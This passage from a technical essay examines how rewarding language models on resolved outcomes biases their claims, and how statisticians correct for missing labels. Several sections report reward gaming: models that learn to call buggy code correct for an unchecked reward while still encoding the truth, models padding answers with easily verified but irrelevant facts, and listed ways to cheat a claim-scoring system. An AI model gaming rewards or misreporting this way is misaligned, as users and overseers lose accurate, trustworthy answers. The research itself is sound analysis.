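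The effect could be small, because reinforcement learning trains a model only on the scores of its own answers. If none of its guesses names the new prime minister, the scores don't reveal the name. They reveal more on a yes-or-no question, because if higher probabilities score better, the answer must be yes. The danger Paleka and colleagues describe is therefore probably greater for data sets like *Future-as-Label* than for OpenForesight.

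### What people's long-range forecasts add

People have been making long-range forecasts for much longer than language models have, and some of those forecasts have now resolved. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the experts a reasonable chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage at short range.

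This offers some support for extending short-range results to long-range questions within the same subject. A model that beats simple rules on next month's questions about nuclear programmes deserves more trust on questions about their next decade than one that does not. But two subjects are very few to generalize from, and the experts did not gain their knowledge by training on thousands of short-horizon labels.

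In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for past forecasts with horizons of at least ten years and found that most were too vague to score and came without probabilities. Muehlhauser concluded that there is little good evidence on whether long-range forecasting is feasible. The long-range forecasts that can be scored are also a selected sample, because they include only those that were worded precisely.

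Annulment also removes more surprises at long horizons, because a question's assumptions are more likely to fail the longer it stays open. A question from 1988 about the Soviet Union's military budget in 2013 would have become unanswerable when the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991. Forecasters who expect continuity will therefore look more accurate than they are on the 25-year questions that do resolve.

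### Why distant questions do not stand in for unresolvable ones

Suppose a model nevertheless did very well on questions that took 25 years to resolve. That would be a reason to trust it on claims that are merely slow to resolve, such as the effect of a drug over ten years, if they resembled the test questions in subject and wording. It would be a much weaker reason to trust it on claims that never resolve because they are vague or their condition is never met. Taking 25 years to resolve doesn't give a question either problem, and every question in the test would have had an agreed way of settling it from the start.

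The model could also succeed for reasons that don't help with other kinds of claims. It might predict borders well because it has learned that they rarely move. That knowledge doesn't help it judge whether a war began mainly because one government misread another's intentions, which is hard because the model must weigh causes and decide what "mainly" requires. Even a long record of correct border forecasts would not reveal mistakes in that judgment.

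The problem also arises with conditional claims, even when they are worded precisely. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when the economy is strong, and unemployment may stay low for a while afterwards. A model that has learned this pattern could forecast unemployment accurately after every rate rise and every decision to leave rates alone. It could still be wrong about what would have happened if the bank had made the opposite choice in the same month, which is what an adviser to the bank wants to know.

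## Will a rewarded model drift towards claims that are quick and easy to check?

In the cases discussed so far, someone else chose the questions the model answered. Training only on questions that resolve can give the model wrong probabilities, but it can't choose different questions. Turtel and colleagues stress that the outcomes they train on do not depend on the model, and their list of questions doesn't depend on it either. The usual training method also gives easy questions no advantage. Chandak and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces an attempt at a question only if it scores above the model's average for that question. An easy question raises the average along with the score of each attempt, so no attempt gains from it.

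A model that writes a report or answers an open-ended question chooses which claims to make. If developers reward it according to how those claims turn out, its reward depends on that choice as well as on the probabilities it assigns. Whether it learns to favour claims that resolve soon depends on the reward developers give to claims without a label.

### A choice between two claims

Suppose someone who wants to open a café near a planned railway station asks a model what to expect, and the model can make only one claim. It could predict that the council will approve the station's budget next week, or that rents around the station will be at least 20% higher in five years. The rent claim is more useful to someone about to sign a ten-year lease. The training window is one year, so only the budget claim ever gets a label. The model gives the budget claim its correct probability, 80%, and gets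 an average Brier score of 0.16.

Policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs, raise the probability of outputs that earn more than average. For any claim, let ρ be its resolution probability within the window, s its average reward if it resolves, and u the reward that the developer enters if it does not. The expected reward for making the claim is

v = ρs + (1 − ρ)u = u + ρ(s − u).

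In the simplest version, each claim has an adjustable weight θ, and the model makes the claim with probability π, proportional to e^θ. Each update changes θ in proportion to π(v − v̄), where v̄ is the average of v over everything the model might say. The update has no term for the claim's usefulness. A claim's reward rises with its probability of resolving if resolved claims earn more than u (s > u), and falls if they earn less.

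| How the developer treats a missing label | Budget claim earns | Rent claim earns | The model moves towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enters zero; resolved claims earn 1 minus the Brier score | 0.84 | 0 | the budget claim |
| Enters zero; resolved claims earn minus the Brier score | −0.16 | 0 | the rent claim |
| Drops the claim; compares resolved claims with their own average | 0 after the comparison | nothing | neither |

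The rewards in the top two rows differ only by a constant. Both are proper, so they teach the same probabilities, and they would be interchangeable if every claim resolved. When some labels are missing, they push the model's choice of claim in opposite directions. Suppose the model starts out making each claim half the time and takes steps of size 0.1. Under the positive reward, it needs about 80 updates to reach 90% budget claims. Under the penalty, it needs about 415 updates to reach 90% rent claims, because the rewards for the two claims are closer together.

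The move towards the rent claim shouldn't count as a success for the penalty, because any claim that cannot resolve in time would gain just as much. That includes "the station will change the character of the area", which is too vague ever to be wrong. A developer who worries only about short horizons could switch to a penalty and end up with a model that produces no definite claims.

Dropping unlabelled claims does not by itself make a missing label neutral. If rewards are not compared to an average, a reward of zero adds nothing to a policy-gradient update, so dropping a claim has the same effect as giving it a reward of zero. If rewards are compared to the average over resolved claims only, dropping an unlabelled claim has the same effect as giving it that average, so the missing label counts neither for nor against the claim.

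The rent claim's share can still fall indirectly. Suppose the model can also predict that the council will hold its scheduled meeting next week, which is 99% likely and has an average Brier score of about 0.01. The meeting claim scores better than the resolved average and the budget claim scores worse, so the model shifts from the budget claim to the meeting claim. The rent claim's θ never changes, but its share also depends on the weights of the other two. If all three claims start at a third, then when the budget claim has fallen to 1%, the rent claim is at 10% and the meeting claim is at 89%. The model ends up mostly making the quick and easy claim because it is the most predictable, and this would happen even if every claim resolved.

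A real language model has no separate weight for each claim, so an update that makes one claim more likely also affects others with similar wording or subject matter. The simple model therefore predicts the direction of the drift better than its speed.

### An experiment with a verdict nobody can check

The closest test of this reasoning is in *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026). In one task, a model reads a short Python function and says whether it is correct. If the model calls the function buggy, it must supply an input on which the function fails, and a program can check that input. No test can confirm a verdict of "correct", since passing tests doesn't rule out a mistake. The model earns r for a counterexample that works, nothing for one that doesn't, and b for every verdict of "correct", without any check.

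When the function is buggy, a model whose counterexamples work with probability p earns pr on average by saying it is buggy, and b by calling it correct. Here b corresponds to u. The prediction is that the model will stay honest if pr/b is above 1 and otherwise learn to call buggy functions correct.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on two code models, four versions of a logic task, and school mathematics with "I don't know" as the safe answer. They counted a run as collapsed if the model ended up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, and runs well below 1 mostly did. Runs just below 1 could collapse or recover, because training also improved the model's counterexamples and so raised p. On one logic task, all four runs at a ratio of 0.95 recovered. To confirm that this improvement caused the recoveries, they rewarded the honest verdict at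 random in other runs, with the same average reward at the start. They paired nine of these random-reward runs with ordinary runs below the threshold, and all nine random-reward runs collapsed.

Rewarding the checkable verdict too heavily caused the opposite error, as the models drifted towards that verdict and became less accurate. Before this training, the two code models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. After 100 steps, the figures were 79% and 78% at a ratio of 2, but only 45% and 52% at a ratio of 3. The reward on correct programs still favoured the right verdict, but training the models to say "buggy" about faulty programs also led them to report bugs in correct ones.

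The collapsed models still encoded which statements were true. On one of the logic tasks, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal activations to tell true statements from false ones, and applied it unchanged to the collapsed models. It still ranked a random true statement above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time. So what a model asserts can change much more than what it has learned about the world.

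All these models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and many of the results near the threshold rest on one or two runs. The experiment supports the rule about how to score an uncheckable answer, but it doesn't test the effect of horizons, because the models chose between two verdicts on the same program and both were scored immediately.

### Retreating to "Unknown"

A model that answers set questions still has some choice if it can decline to commit to an answer. On OpenForesight, a set of questions written from news articles, a model gives a short answer and a probability q that it is right. Chandak and colleagues' version of the Brier score gives 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one, so an answer given with zero confidence scores zero whether it is right or wrong.

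A model trained on this score alone answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a point for every right answer cut that to about 4%, improved accuracy and left the Brier score as good as before. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence q, so it does not reward misstating it. Rewarding accuracy alone also worked poorly, because the resulting model's probabilities scored worse than constant zero confidence would have.

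The extra point for a correct answer helped because it raises the average reward for guessing. If the model's best guess is right with probability a and the model states probability q, the Brier reward averages 2aq − q². An honest guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0025, barely better than "Unknown". If the model is overconfident and puts the same guess at 20%, it loses 0.02 on average and would do better to answer "Unknown". With the extra point, the honest guess earns 0.0525 and the overconfident one 0.03. Chandak and colleagues attribute the model's reluctance to try out answers to the tiny rewards for hard questions. Overconfidence early in training probably made this worse.

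Every question in this experiment had a label, so missing labels did not cause the retreat. The model retreated because a noncommittal answer earned zero and a committed answer to a hard question earned hardly more. Many useful claims about the distant future are also unlikely to prove correct, so they would face the same disadvantage even if somebody could score them in time.

### True statements that miss the point

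Researchers have seen a stronger drift in long answers, where a model picks dozens of claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta to write answers with fewer false statements. They scored each answer with VeriScore, which automatically splits a text into checkable claims and searches the web for evidence for each one. Precision is the share of these claims that the search results support. A true claim that the search cannot confirm lowers precision as much as a false one does.

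Precision alone invites short answers, because a single safe fact can score 100%. The researchers therefore tried an additional reward for detail, which grows with the number of supported claims, and one for relevance, which the model earns when a language-model judge prefers its answer to a reference answer. These are the averages over six sets of questions, with GPT-4o choosing between each trained model's answers and the untrained model's:

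| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

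Adding the detail reward to the precision reward improved both precision and the number of supported claims, but it led to the least popular answers in the table. Chen and colleagues found that the model had filled its answers with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Such facts are much easier to confirm with a search than facts about one lawyer's career.

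The relevance reward fixed most of the problem but lowered precision by about six points. Giving detail ten times more weight brought the problem back, even with the relevance reward still in place, and GPT-4o judged the answers better only 45.7% of the time. The researchers did not have people check the facts or the preferences, because that would have been too expensive, so the win rates reflect only one language model's judgments.

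Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025) found a similar pattern with a different model and reward. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with a factual reward that depended only on how likely its claims were to be true. On one benchmark, precision rose from 0.435 to 0.724, but recall, which measures how many relevant facts an answer covers, fell from 0.661 to 0.369. On another, a judge preferred the trained model's answers only 36.8% of the time. The total reward also included a small term for general quality, which was evidently too weak to prevent this.

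To fix this, they rewarded the model partly for covering a checklist. They built the checklist before training by having the untrained model answer each question eight times and keeping the important claims that Wikipedia supported. Recall recovered to 0.681, precision was 0.552, still well above its starting point, and the win rate reached 94.6%. The checklist gives the model less choice over which claims to make, so the model is closer to a forecaster answering set questions. But the checklist can contain only facts that Wikipedia settles, so it would leave out an important claim that nobody has resolved.

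In both studies, models changed what they wrote about when rewarded for claims that could be verified as true. But a search or an encyclopedia can settle these claims immediately, and a relevant fact about a person differs from an irrelevant one in many ways besides how easy it is to confirm. The studies therefore do not establish that the same models would prefer claims about next week to claims about the next decade.

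### What people do when some work is easier to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. Stronger rewards for the measurable tasks draw effort away from the others, so when both matter, a fixed wage can be better than a bonus. For instance, a teacher whose pay depends on test results has less reason to spend time encouraging curiosity or creative thinking. By the same reasoning, a developer may do better to give resolved outcomes only a modest weight in the reward, even if the labels are perfectly accurate.

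To show that a cancer drug prolongs life, a company generally has to follow patients until enough of them have died, which takes much longer for early cancers than for advanced ones. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compares two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A company paid for the trial in patients whose cancer had spread, which followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took 3 years in all. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the trial in patients whose cancer was still confined to the prostate, which followed them for a median of 9.1 years and took 18 years in all.

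The pattern held across trials registered between 1973 and 2011. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread, which had a five-year survival rate of about 10%. Just over 6,000 were for localized cancers, which had a survival rate of about 70%, and only about 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Comparing types and stages of cancer, Budish and colleagues found 8.7% fewer trials for every additional ten percentage points of five-year survival. Adjusting for the number of patients did not weaken the relationship.

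Two further comparisons make it less likely that this is simply because early cancers offer fewer promising ideas or because patients with advanced cancer need treatment more urgently. First, regulators accept blood counts and related measures as evidence for leukaemias and lymphomas, so a trial need not wait for deaths. Among cancers where such substitutes are allowed, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials. Second, although publicly funded trials were also rarer for cancers with longer survival, the decline was steeper for privately funded trials. Some preference for quick projects is reasonable because patients benefit sooner, but companies seem to favour them more than this justifies. Budish and colleagues estimate that American patients diagnosed in 2003 alone lost about 890,000 years of life because of the longer waits.

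*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, a 2018 study of cancer trials in the least developed countries, disputes the general pattern. It found that companies mainly sponsored trials on breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, most of which have high survival rates even at a fairly late stage. But these cancers are also very common, and a large market may make up for a long trial. The finding is compatible with the result from Budish and colleagues, whose comparison of cancers adjusts for the number of patients.

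American patents usually last 20 years from filing, and companies often file when they discover a drug, so an 18-year trial can use up most of the time in which they could sell it without competition. This resembles a training window, where a label that arrives after the window closes is no use for training. Companies may also be too impatient for other reasons, and the study does not separate the two causes. Unlike managers, who avoid long trials because they foresee the delay, a language model needs no foresight or impatience to drift. It is enough that updates reinforce only the claims that have labels. The model can also pick up human habits from its training data, for example from prediction markets, where sports account for most of the trading.

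Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) extends the worry to society as a whole. Christiano argues that machine learning makes measurable goals, such as persuading someone or reducing reported crime, easier to pursue than the goals behind them, such as helping that person find out what is true or actually preventing crime. If measurable goals come to guide most decisions, he argues, people may gradually lose the ability to steer towards what they care about. He describes the direction of this change but does not estimate its speed. The experiments with long answers show the same mechanism on a small scale.

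### How to measure a drift in horizon

No published study appears to have measured whether a model trained on real-world outcomes starts to make shorter-term claims. Reddy and Karmakar (2026) discuss a related risk in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*. They propose training a model to break its reasoning into claims with probabilities, which are scored immediately by a learned predictor and later against real outcomes. They list several ways a model could cheat such a system, including making only claims that are easy to settle and deliberately delaying settlement.

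Reddy and Karmakar's experiments address a related fear, that training on outcomes teaches a model to keep its probabilities safely near the overall average. In a toy task, a model estimated the chance that a small program would match at least two of eight examples. Over twelve rounds of training on outcomes, the part of the Brier score that measures how usefully probabilities depart from the average roughly doubled, from 0.051 to 0.101, and calibration did not get worse. But the wording of the claims was fixed, and they say they did not test a system that selects its claims strategically.

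They suggest preventing such selection by explicitly rewarding that part of the score. This would not stop a model from choosing trivial claims. If half of its claims were "the sun will rise tomorrow", at 100%, and half were "the sun will not rise tomorrow", at 0%, its probabilities would be as far as possible from the average of 50%, and always in the right direction.

A direct test could use the past. Researchers would take a model whose training data end in, say, 2020 and ask it open-ended questions as of that date, such as what somebody should know before investing in a certain country. For each question the model would write five claims, each with a deadline and a probability. The researchers would already know how most claims with deadlines up to 2025 had turned out, but the reward would use only labels available within a year. They could then train copies of the model in five ways:

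- enter zero for missing labels and pay 1 minus the Brier score for the rest;
- enter zero for missing labels and charge the Brier score for the rest;
- drop claims without labels and compare the others with their own average;
- use every label up to 2025, regardless of the window;
- use every label up to 2025, but delete as many at random as the one-year window would remove, and enter zero for those under the positive reward.

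After training, the researchers would give all five copies new questions and record the horizons of their claims and the share too vague to resolve. Readers would rate how useful the answers were without knowing which copy wrote them. The simple model predicts shorter horizons with the positive reward and longer or vaguer claims with the penalty. If horizons shortened just as much in the copy that had every label, the cause would be that near events are easier to predict. The copy with random deletions would show whether losing labels matters in itself or only when the loss depends on the horizon. Each version would need several runs, since Bottman and Oblomkov found that runs with identical settings can end very differently near the threshold.

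The main practical difficulty is finding a capable model with no training data from after 2020. Researchers could train one on older text, which is expensive, or use a simulated economy in which five years pass in a few minutes. A simulation would give cleaner labels but weaker evidence about the claims people ask models to make.

### Why the drift may be mild

In the forecasting projects described so far, developers choose the questions, so they can include long-term subjects. Users can also ask about such subjects, such as rents in five years. A drift in what a model volunteers would matter less if it still answered these questions well. Training on past events made Chandak and colleagues' model more consistent on average even on questions with deadlines as late as 2028.

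Developers also rarely train on a reward for outcomes alone. They often add a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the starting model. In the café example, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty multiplies the original odds between the two claims by e^(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference between their rewards. With the positive reward, Δ is 0.84. If the odds start even and β is 1, the drift stops when the model makes the budget claim 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, it stops only above 99.9%. A strong penalty therefore limits the drift, but it also limits what the model can learn from the labels.

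Another easy measure is to reward relevance. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a relevance term worth at most 0.1 was enough to make the answers more popular than the untrained model's. The details matter, since Li and colleagues' weak quality term failed where their checklist succeeded, but both successful remedies were simple. Comparing resolved claims only with one another takes no extra work, and the possibility of a random audit would give a model some incentive to be careful even with claims that will probably never resolve.

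Some drift towards easily checked claims might be welcome, because a reader who can check a few of a model's claims can better judge how far to rely on the rest. A café owner, for example, can watch the council vote and see whether the model was right. An answer with one checkable claim about the budget and one about future rents would be better than either claim alone.

A relevance reward or a direct question can get the model to make the more useful claims about rents in five years again, but neither makes those claims more accurate. The judge that rates their relevance can't predict rents any better than the model can, and the training window still closes after one year, so no label ever corrects the model's probabilities for these claims.

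## Can the bias be corrected with the labels at hand?

Of the 1,000 takeover rumours in the earlier example, 320 have resolved, and 180 of those were true. A model trained on these labels predicts a 56% chance that a rumour is true, but the correct figure is 30%. Statisticians have many ways to correct for missing labels, and each relies on an assumption in their place. The rumours are a useful test of these methods because we know the correct figure.

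### Bounds

The ranges given earlier for the yes-rate on Metaculus are examples of the economist Charles Manski's bounds, which assume nothing about the missing labels. For the rumours, the bounds are 18% if none of the 680 unresolved ones is true and 86% if all of them are. The interval is 68 percentage points wide because 68% of the labels are missing. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) describes selective labels as an identification problem, which means that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine the answer.

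The bounds are too wide even to choose between two models. Over all 1,000 rumours, a model that assigns every rumour a 30% probability of being true has a better Brier score than one that assigns 56% if fewer than 43% of the rumours are true. The data are consistent with shares both below and above 43%.

The interval narrows considerably under the mild assumption that true rumours resolve at least as often as false ones. At most 56% of all rumours are then true, which is also the estimate from a model trained only on the labels. A developer who must choose one number can limit the worst possible loss in Brier score by choosing the midpoint of the interval, which is 52% for Manski's bounds and 37% for the narrower interval.

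### Weighting and doubly robust estimation

Inverse probability weighting counts each labelled claim 1/P(R = 1 | X) times, so that it also stands in for similar claims without labels. In the earlier example, staff check every rumour about listed companies but only one in ten about private ones. If there are 500 rumours of each kind, and 40% of those about listed companies and 20% of those about private ones are true, staff check 550 rumours and find that 38% are true. Counting each private label ten times gives 300 true rumours out of 1,000, or 30%, which is the correct share.

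Weighting by inverse resolution probability doesn't work for the takeover rumours. They all look alike, so the estimated resolution probability is 32% for each. Every label gets the same weight, 1/0.32 = 3.125, and the share of true rumours stays at 56%. The right weights would be 1/0.6 for true rumours and 1/0.2 for false ones, but the labels are not enough to estimate those two rates.

Schubert and colleagues found the same in a simulation of heart patients, where testing depended partly on a clinical sign that was not among the model's inputs. Weighting by the chance of a test, estimated from those inputs alone, left the AUROC among untested patients at 0.378, the same as without weighting. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on the sign, raised it to 0.638 and improved the Brier score from 0.325 to 0.183. The model still made its predictions without the sign, so a platform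 that records why its staff checked each question could help a developer calculate better weights, even if those records are never used as model inputs.

Doubly robust estimation combines weighting with a model of the outcome. If m(X) is that model's prediction and e(X) is the estimated resolution probability, the estimate is the average over all claims of

m(X) + R(Y − m(X)) / e(X).

The second term uses the model's errors on labelled claims to correct its predictions for all claims. The estimate is right in large samples if either m or e is right, as long as labels are missing at random and every kind of claim has some chance of being labelled. The rumours fail the first condition because a hidden cause affects which ones get labelled. Even if the developer happens to start from the correct prediction of 30%, more than 30% of the labelled rumours are true, so the second term adds 26 points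 and the estimate becomes 56%.

Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that both methods also become unstable when labels are rare. A label with a 1% chance of arriving gets a weight of 100, so a few unusual claims can dominate the result.

### Filling in the missing labels

Developers can guess the missing labels instead of weighting the ones they have. Lenders call this reject inference when they estimate how rejected applicants would have repaid. Coston and colleagues filled in missing outcomes with a model's predictions and found that this could produce smaller differences between groups than reweighting did.

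Expectation-maximisation gives each unlabelled claim a pseudo-label equal to the model's current probability, retrains the model on all the claims, updates the pseudo-labels, and repeats. Starting from the correct 30%, the developer would count the 180 known true rumours plus 30% of the 680 unlabelled ones, which is 38% of the total. The next rounds would give 44%, then 48%, eventually levelling off at 56%. The unlabelled rumours add no information because their labels come from the model's own predictions.

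Chang and Wiens adapted the method for hospitals that record untested patients as healthy and test some groups less than others. They added a term that lowers predictions for untested patients, more strongly where testing is common. In simulations and on clinical data about sepsis, this narrowed the performance gap between groups without making the ranking of patients less accurate. Developers face a similar situation when an automatic resolver treats a lack of news as a no and some countries get less news coverage than others. But the method assumes that the outcome depends only on the model's inputs, and is meant for ranking. On the takeover rumours, it would settle at about 64%, even further from the truth. It also cannot learn about cases that have no chance of being tested.

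### When the inputs do not reveal the outcome

Even with the true weights, the model in Schubert and colleagues' simulation ranked untested patients only moderately well. The disease left no trace in the model's inputs for 70% of the simulated patients who had it, so correcting for selection stopped the model from learning a false pattern but could not help it identify those patients.

The same problem appeared in the data from real patients. In the data from Chongqing, a model recognized one type of heart attack, STEMI, with an AUROC of 0.908, but unstable angina with only 0.618. About 70% of the patients with acute coronary syndrome, the broad diagnosis that covers both, had unstable angina. A model trained on the broad diagnosis was barely better than chance for untested patients elsewhere, with an AUROC of 0.517.

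Schubert and colleagues instead train on an outcome that the inputs can reveal, such as a completely blocked artery. They divided the untested patients into ten equal groups by their scores from the model trained on blocked arteries. Within 30 days, 2.7% of patients in the lowest-scoring group and 30.5% in the highest had serious cardiac events.

A developer can also change the target for claims, for example from "The companies are in secret talks" to "The companies will announce a deal within a year". Secret talks may leave no trace in anything the model reads. An announcement is easier to predict from public information, and every claim about one has a label by the end of the year. If all 180 true rumours that resolved did so through an announcement, the right answer to the new question is 18%. The model can learn that without bias, but someone who wants to know about the secret talks learns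 only that their probability is at least 18%.

### Heckman's selection model

In the 1970s the economist James Heckman developed a correction for labels that are missing not at random. It models the selection and the outcome together. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, write it with two equations, here in this section's notation:

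a label arrives if X·a + u > 0, and the outcome is X·b + z.

u and z stand for everything outside X that affects labelling and the outcome. Heckman assumed that they are jointly normal, with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, labels are missing at random. If ρ is positive, labelled cases have higher outcomes than unlabelled ones with the same X, and the model subtracts the difference.

For claims, which are true or false, a common variant counts the claim as true when X·b + z is above zero. With rumours that all look alike, this leaves three unknowns: the share that are true, the share that resolve, and ρ. The data supply only two numbers, 320 resolved and 180 of those true. Each value of ρ therefore leads to a different answer, and all of these fit the data perfectly:

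| Correlation ρ | Share of all rumours that are true |
|---|---|
| 0 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 43% |
| 0.6 | 30% |
| 1 | 18% |

When X varies between claims, the model can estimate ρ, but without further constraints it must rely entirely on the exact shape of the assumed distribution to do so. Balachandar and colleagues call this weak identification and note that yes-or-no outcomes make the problem worse. The estimate is more believable if something affects whether a claim gets a label but has nothing to do with whether the claim is true. For example, fact-checkers may be on holiday when a rumour appears. Statisticians call such a factor an instrument, and in bail cases the choice of judge can serve as one.

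### Lenient and strict decision-makers

New York bail cases mostly go to whichever judge is working in the courtroom at the time, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Contraction, the method from *The Selective Labels Problem*, relies on this. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) applied the same idea to data on 758,027 defendants in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They started with the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9% of their defendants. An algorithm then chose which of these people to detain, riskiest first, until it had detained as many as a stricter group of judges did. Everyone it left free had a known outcome, so the comparison didn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done.

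The second most lenient fifth of judges detained 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants than the most lenient fifth and had 9.9% fewer failures to return to court. By detaining the same number, the algorithm could have reduced failures by 20.1%. The comparison would be unfair if lenient judges were better at spotting risks that the file does not show, but Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign of this. They could not use contraction to study the 17.1% of defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained.

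Contraction compares decisions about whom to release, whereas the developer of a forecasting model needs a probability for every claim. The differences between decision-makers can help with this too. Suppose a platform gives each takeover rumour at random to one of two teams of resolvers. Each team gets 150 true rumours and 350 false ones, and the second team searches more thoroughly:

| | True rumours resolved | False rumours resolved | Total labels |
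|---|---|---|---|
| Quick team | 75 | 35 | 110 |
| Thorough team | 105 | 105 | 210 |

The thorough team labels 100 more rumours than the quick team and finds 30 more true ones. Dividing 30 by 100 gives the correct share of true rumours, 30%. Chen and colleagues generalize this calculation to any number of decision-makers. The calculation works here because the extra effort resolves another 20% of true rumours and another 20% of false ones, so the additional labels are a representative sample. If the quick team had resolved 60 true rumours and the thorough team 120, with each team's count of false rumours unchanged, the calculation would give 60/130, or 46%. Chen and colleagues prove that their formula is right only if a condition of this kind holds, and they consider that condition too strong for many applications.

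Without that condition, two teams still give tighter bounds than one pool of labels. The thorough team alone shows that at least 21% of its rumours are true and at least 21% are false. Because rumours are assigned at random, both teams have the same share of true ones, apart from chance, so that share must lie between 21% and 79%. The best lower and upper bounds can come from different teams. D'Amour describes a similar way to judge a lending algorithm by combining repaid loans from careful officers with defaults from lenient ones. This gives tighter bounds on the algorithm's performance than contraction, which uses only the most lenient group.

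Chen and colleagues tested their methods on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They hid some of the outcomes based on the decisions of ten simulated loan officers. Weighting by the recorded features did little better than ignoring the problem. Training a model to do well in the worst case allowed by the bounds worked better, especially when hidden factors had a strong influence. It even beat the exact formula in a version of the test where the formula's condition held, probably because the formula depends on a ratio that is hard to estimate.

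Another possibility is to extrapolate. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) imagine a judge who releases nearly everyone, so that the average risk of the released defendants is close to that of all defendants. They estimate this risk by extending the trend among real judges with different release rates. Using these estimates, they attributed 68% of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York to discrimination. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), they used random differences between judges to correct prediction algorithms, which also made the predictions more accurate.

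Extrapolation is safer over a short distance. The most lenient New York judges release 83% of defendants, but the two teams of resolvers label only a minority of their rumours. One team labels 22%, of which 68% are true, and the other labels 42%, of which 50% are true. A straight line through these two points predicts that −3% of rumours would be true at full resolution, which is impossible.

A platform could assign questions to its resolvers at random, and a developer could do the same with automatic resolvers. When a lenient bail judge releases more people, their actual behaviour provides the outcomes, but a lenient resolver might produce more labels by accepting weaker evidence, and some of those labels would be wrong. The calculation requires a claim to get the same label from any resolver that resolves it, so resolvers should differ in how hard they look for evidence but demand the same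 amount of proof.

### When nobody ever labels a kind of case

Most of these methods need every kind of claim to have some chance of a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* argues that standard corrections often fail simply because this requirement isn't met, even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, and weighting can't recover their outcomes if none were observed.

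The paper's proposed remedy is to learn from experts where they nearly always agree, by using their decision as the label for any case that had less than a 5% chance of getting one. The researchers tried this on 83,311 reports to a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where outcomes were known only for reports that staff decided to investigate. It made little difference to the overall results because staff were almost certain to dismiss only a few reports. In a second data set with partly artificial outcomes, the ordinary model gave high risks to many reports that staff had rightly dismissed. Adding the staff's decisions corrected this error, which tests on investigated reports alone would not have revealed.

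The method would help with the absurd rumours from the earlier example. Only 69 of those 2,000 rumours resolve, 50 as true and 19 as false, so the chance of a label is below 5%. If everyone in the industry dismisses such rumours, a developer could label the other 1,931 false. A model trained on all 2,000 labels would then estimate a 2.5% chance that such a rumour is true. The correct figure is 5%, and a model trained only on the 69 resolved rumours would estimate 72%. The method doesn't apply to the ordinary rumours because they resolve too often.

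In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed a way to estimate agreement among experts when only one expert has seen each case. They warn that experts may agree because they share a bias, and that the observed data alone cannot show whether agreement means the experts are right. If historians agree about what mainly caused a war, a developer could use their view as a label, but the model would then learn to predict historians' opinions.

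### Using a known total

Balachandar and colleagues instead add facts from outside the data, which they call domain constraints. They studied 54,746 women aged 45 or younger in the UK Biobank, a large health database. About half had a mammogram within ten years, and 3% of those women were found to have breast cancer. National statistics suggested a rate of about 2% among all the women, which implies about 1% among those without a mammogram. The researchers required their model to match the national rate and assumed that some features affect who gets tested only through disease risk. In simulations, both constraints generally made the model's estimates more precise and more accurate.

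Knowing how many of the rumours are true would solve the problem. If 300 of the 1,000 are true and 180 of those have resolved, then 120 of the 680 unresolved ones are true, or 18%. Official statistics provide such totals for some claims, including those about company bankruptcies, but nobody publishes the share of takeover rumours that are true, so the developer would have to estimate it.

### Checking a random sample

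An audit sample can provide that estimate. Suppose the developer picks 100 of the 680 unresolved rumours at random and pays investigators to settle every one, and 18 turn out to be true. The estimated share for all 1,000 rumours is

(180 + 680 × 0.18) / 1,000 = 30%,

with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × 0.68 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 100) = 5 percentage points.

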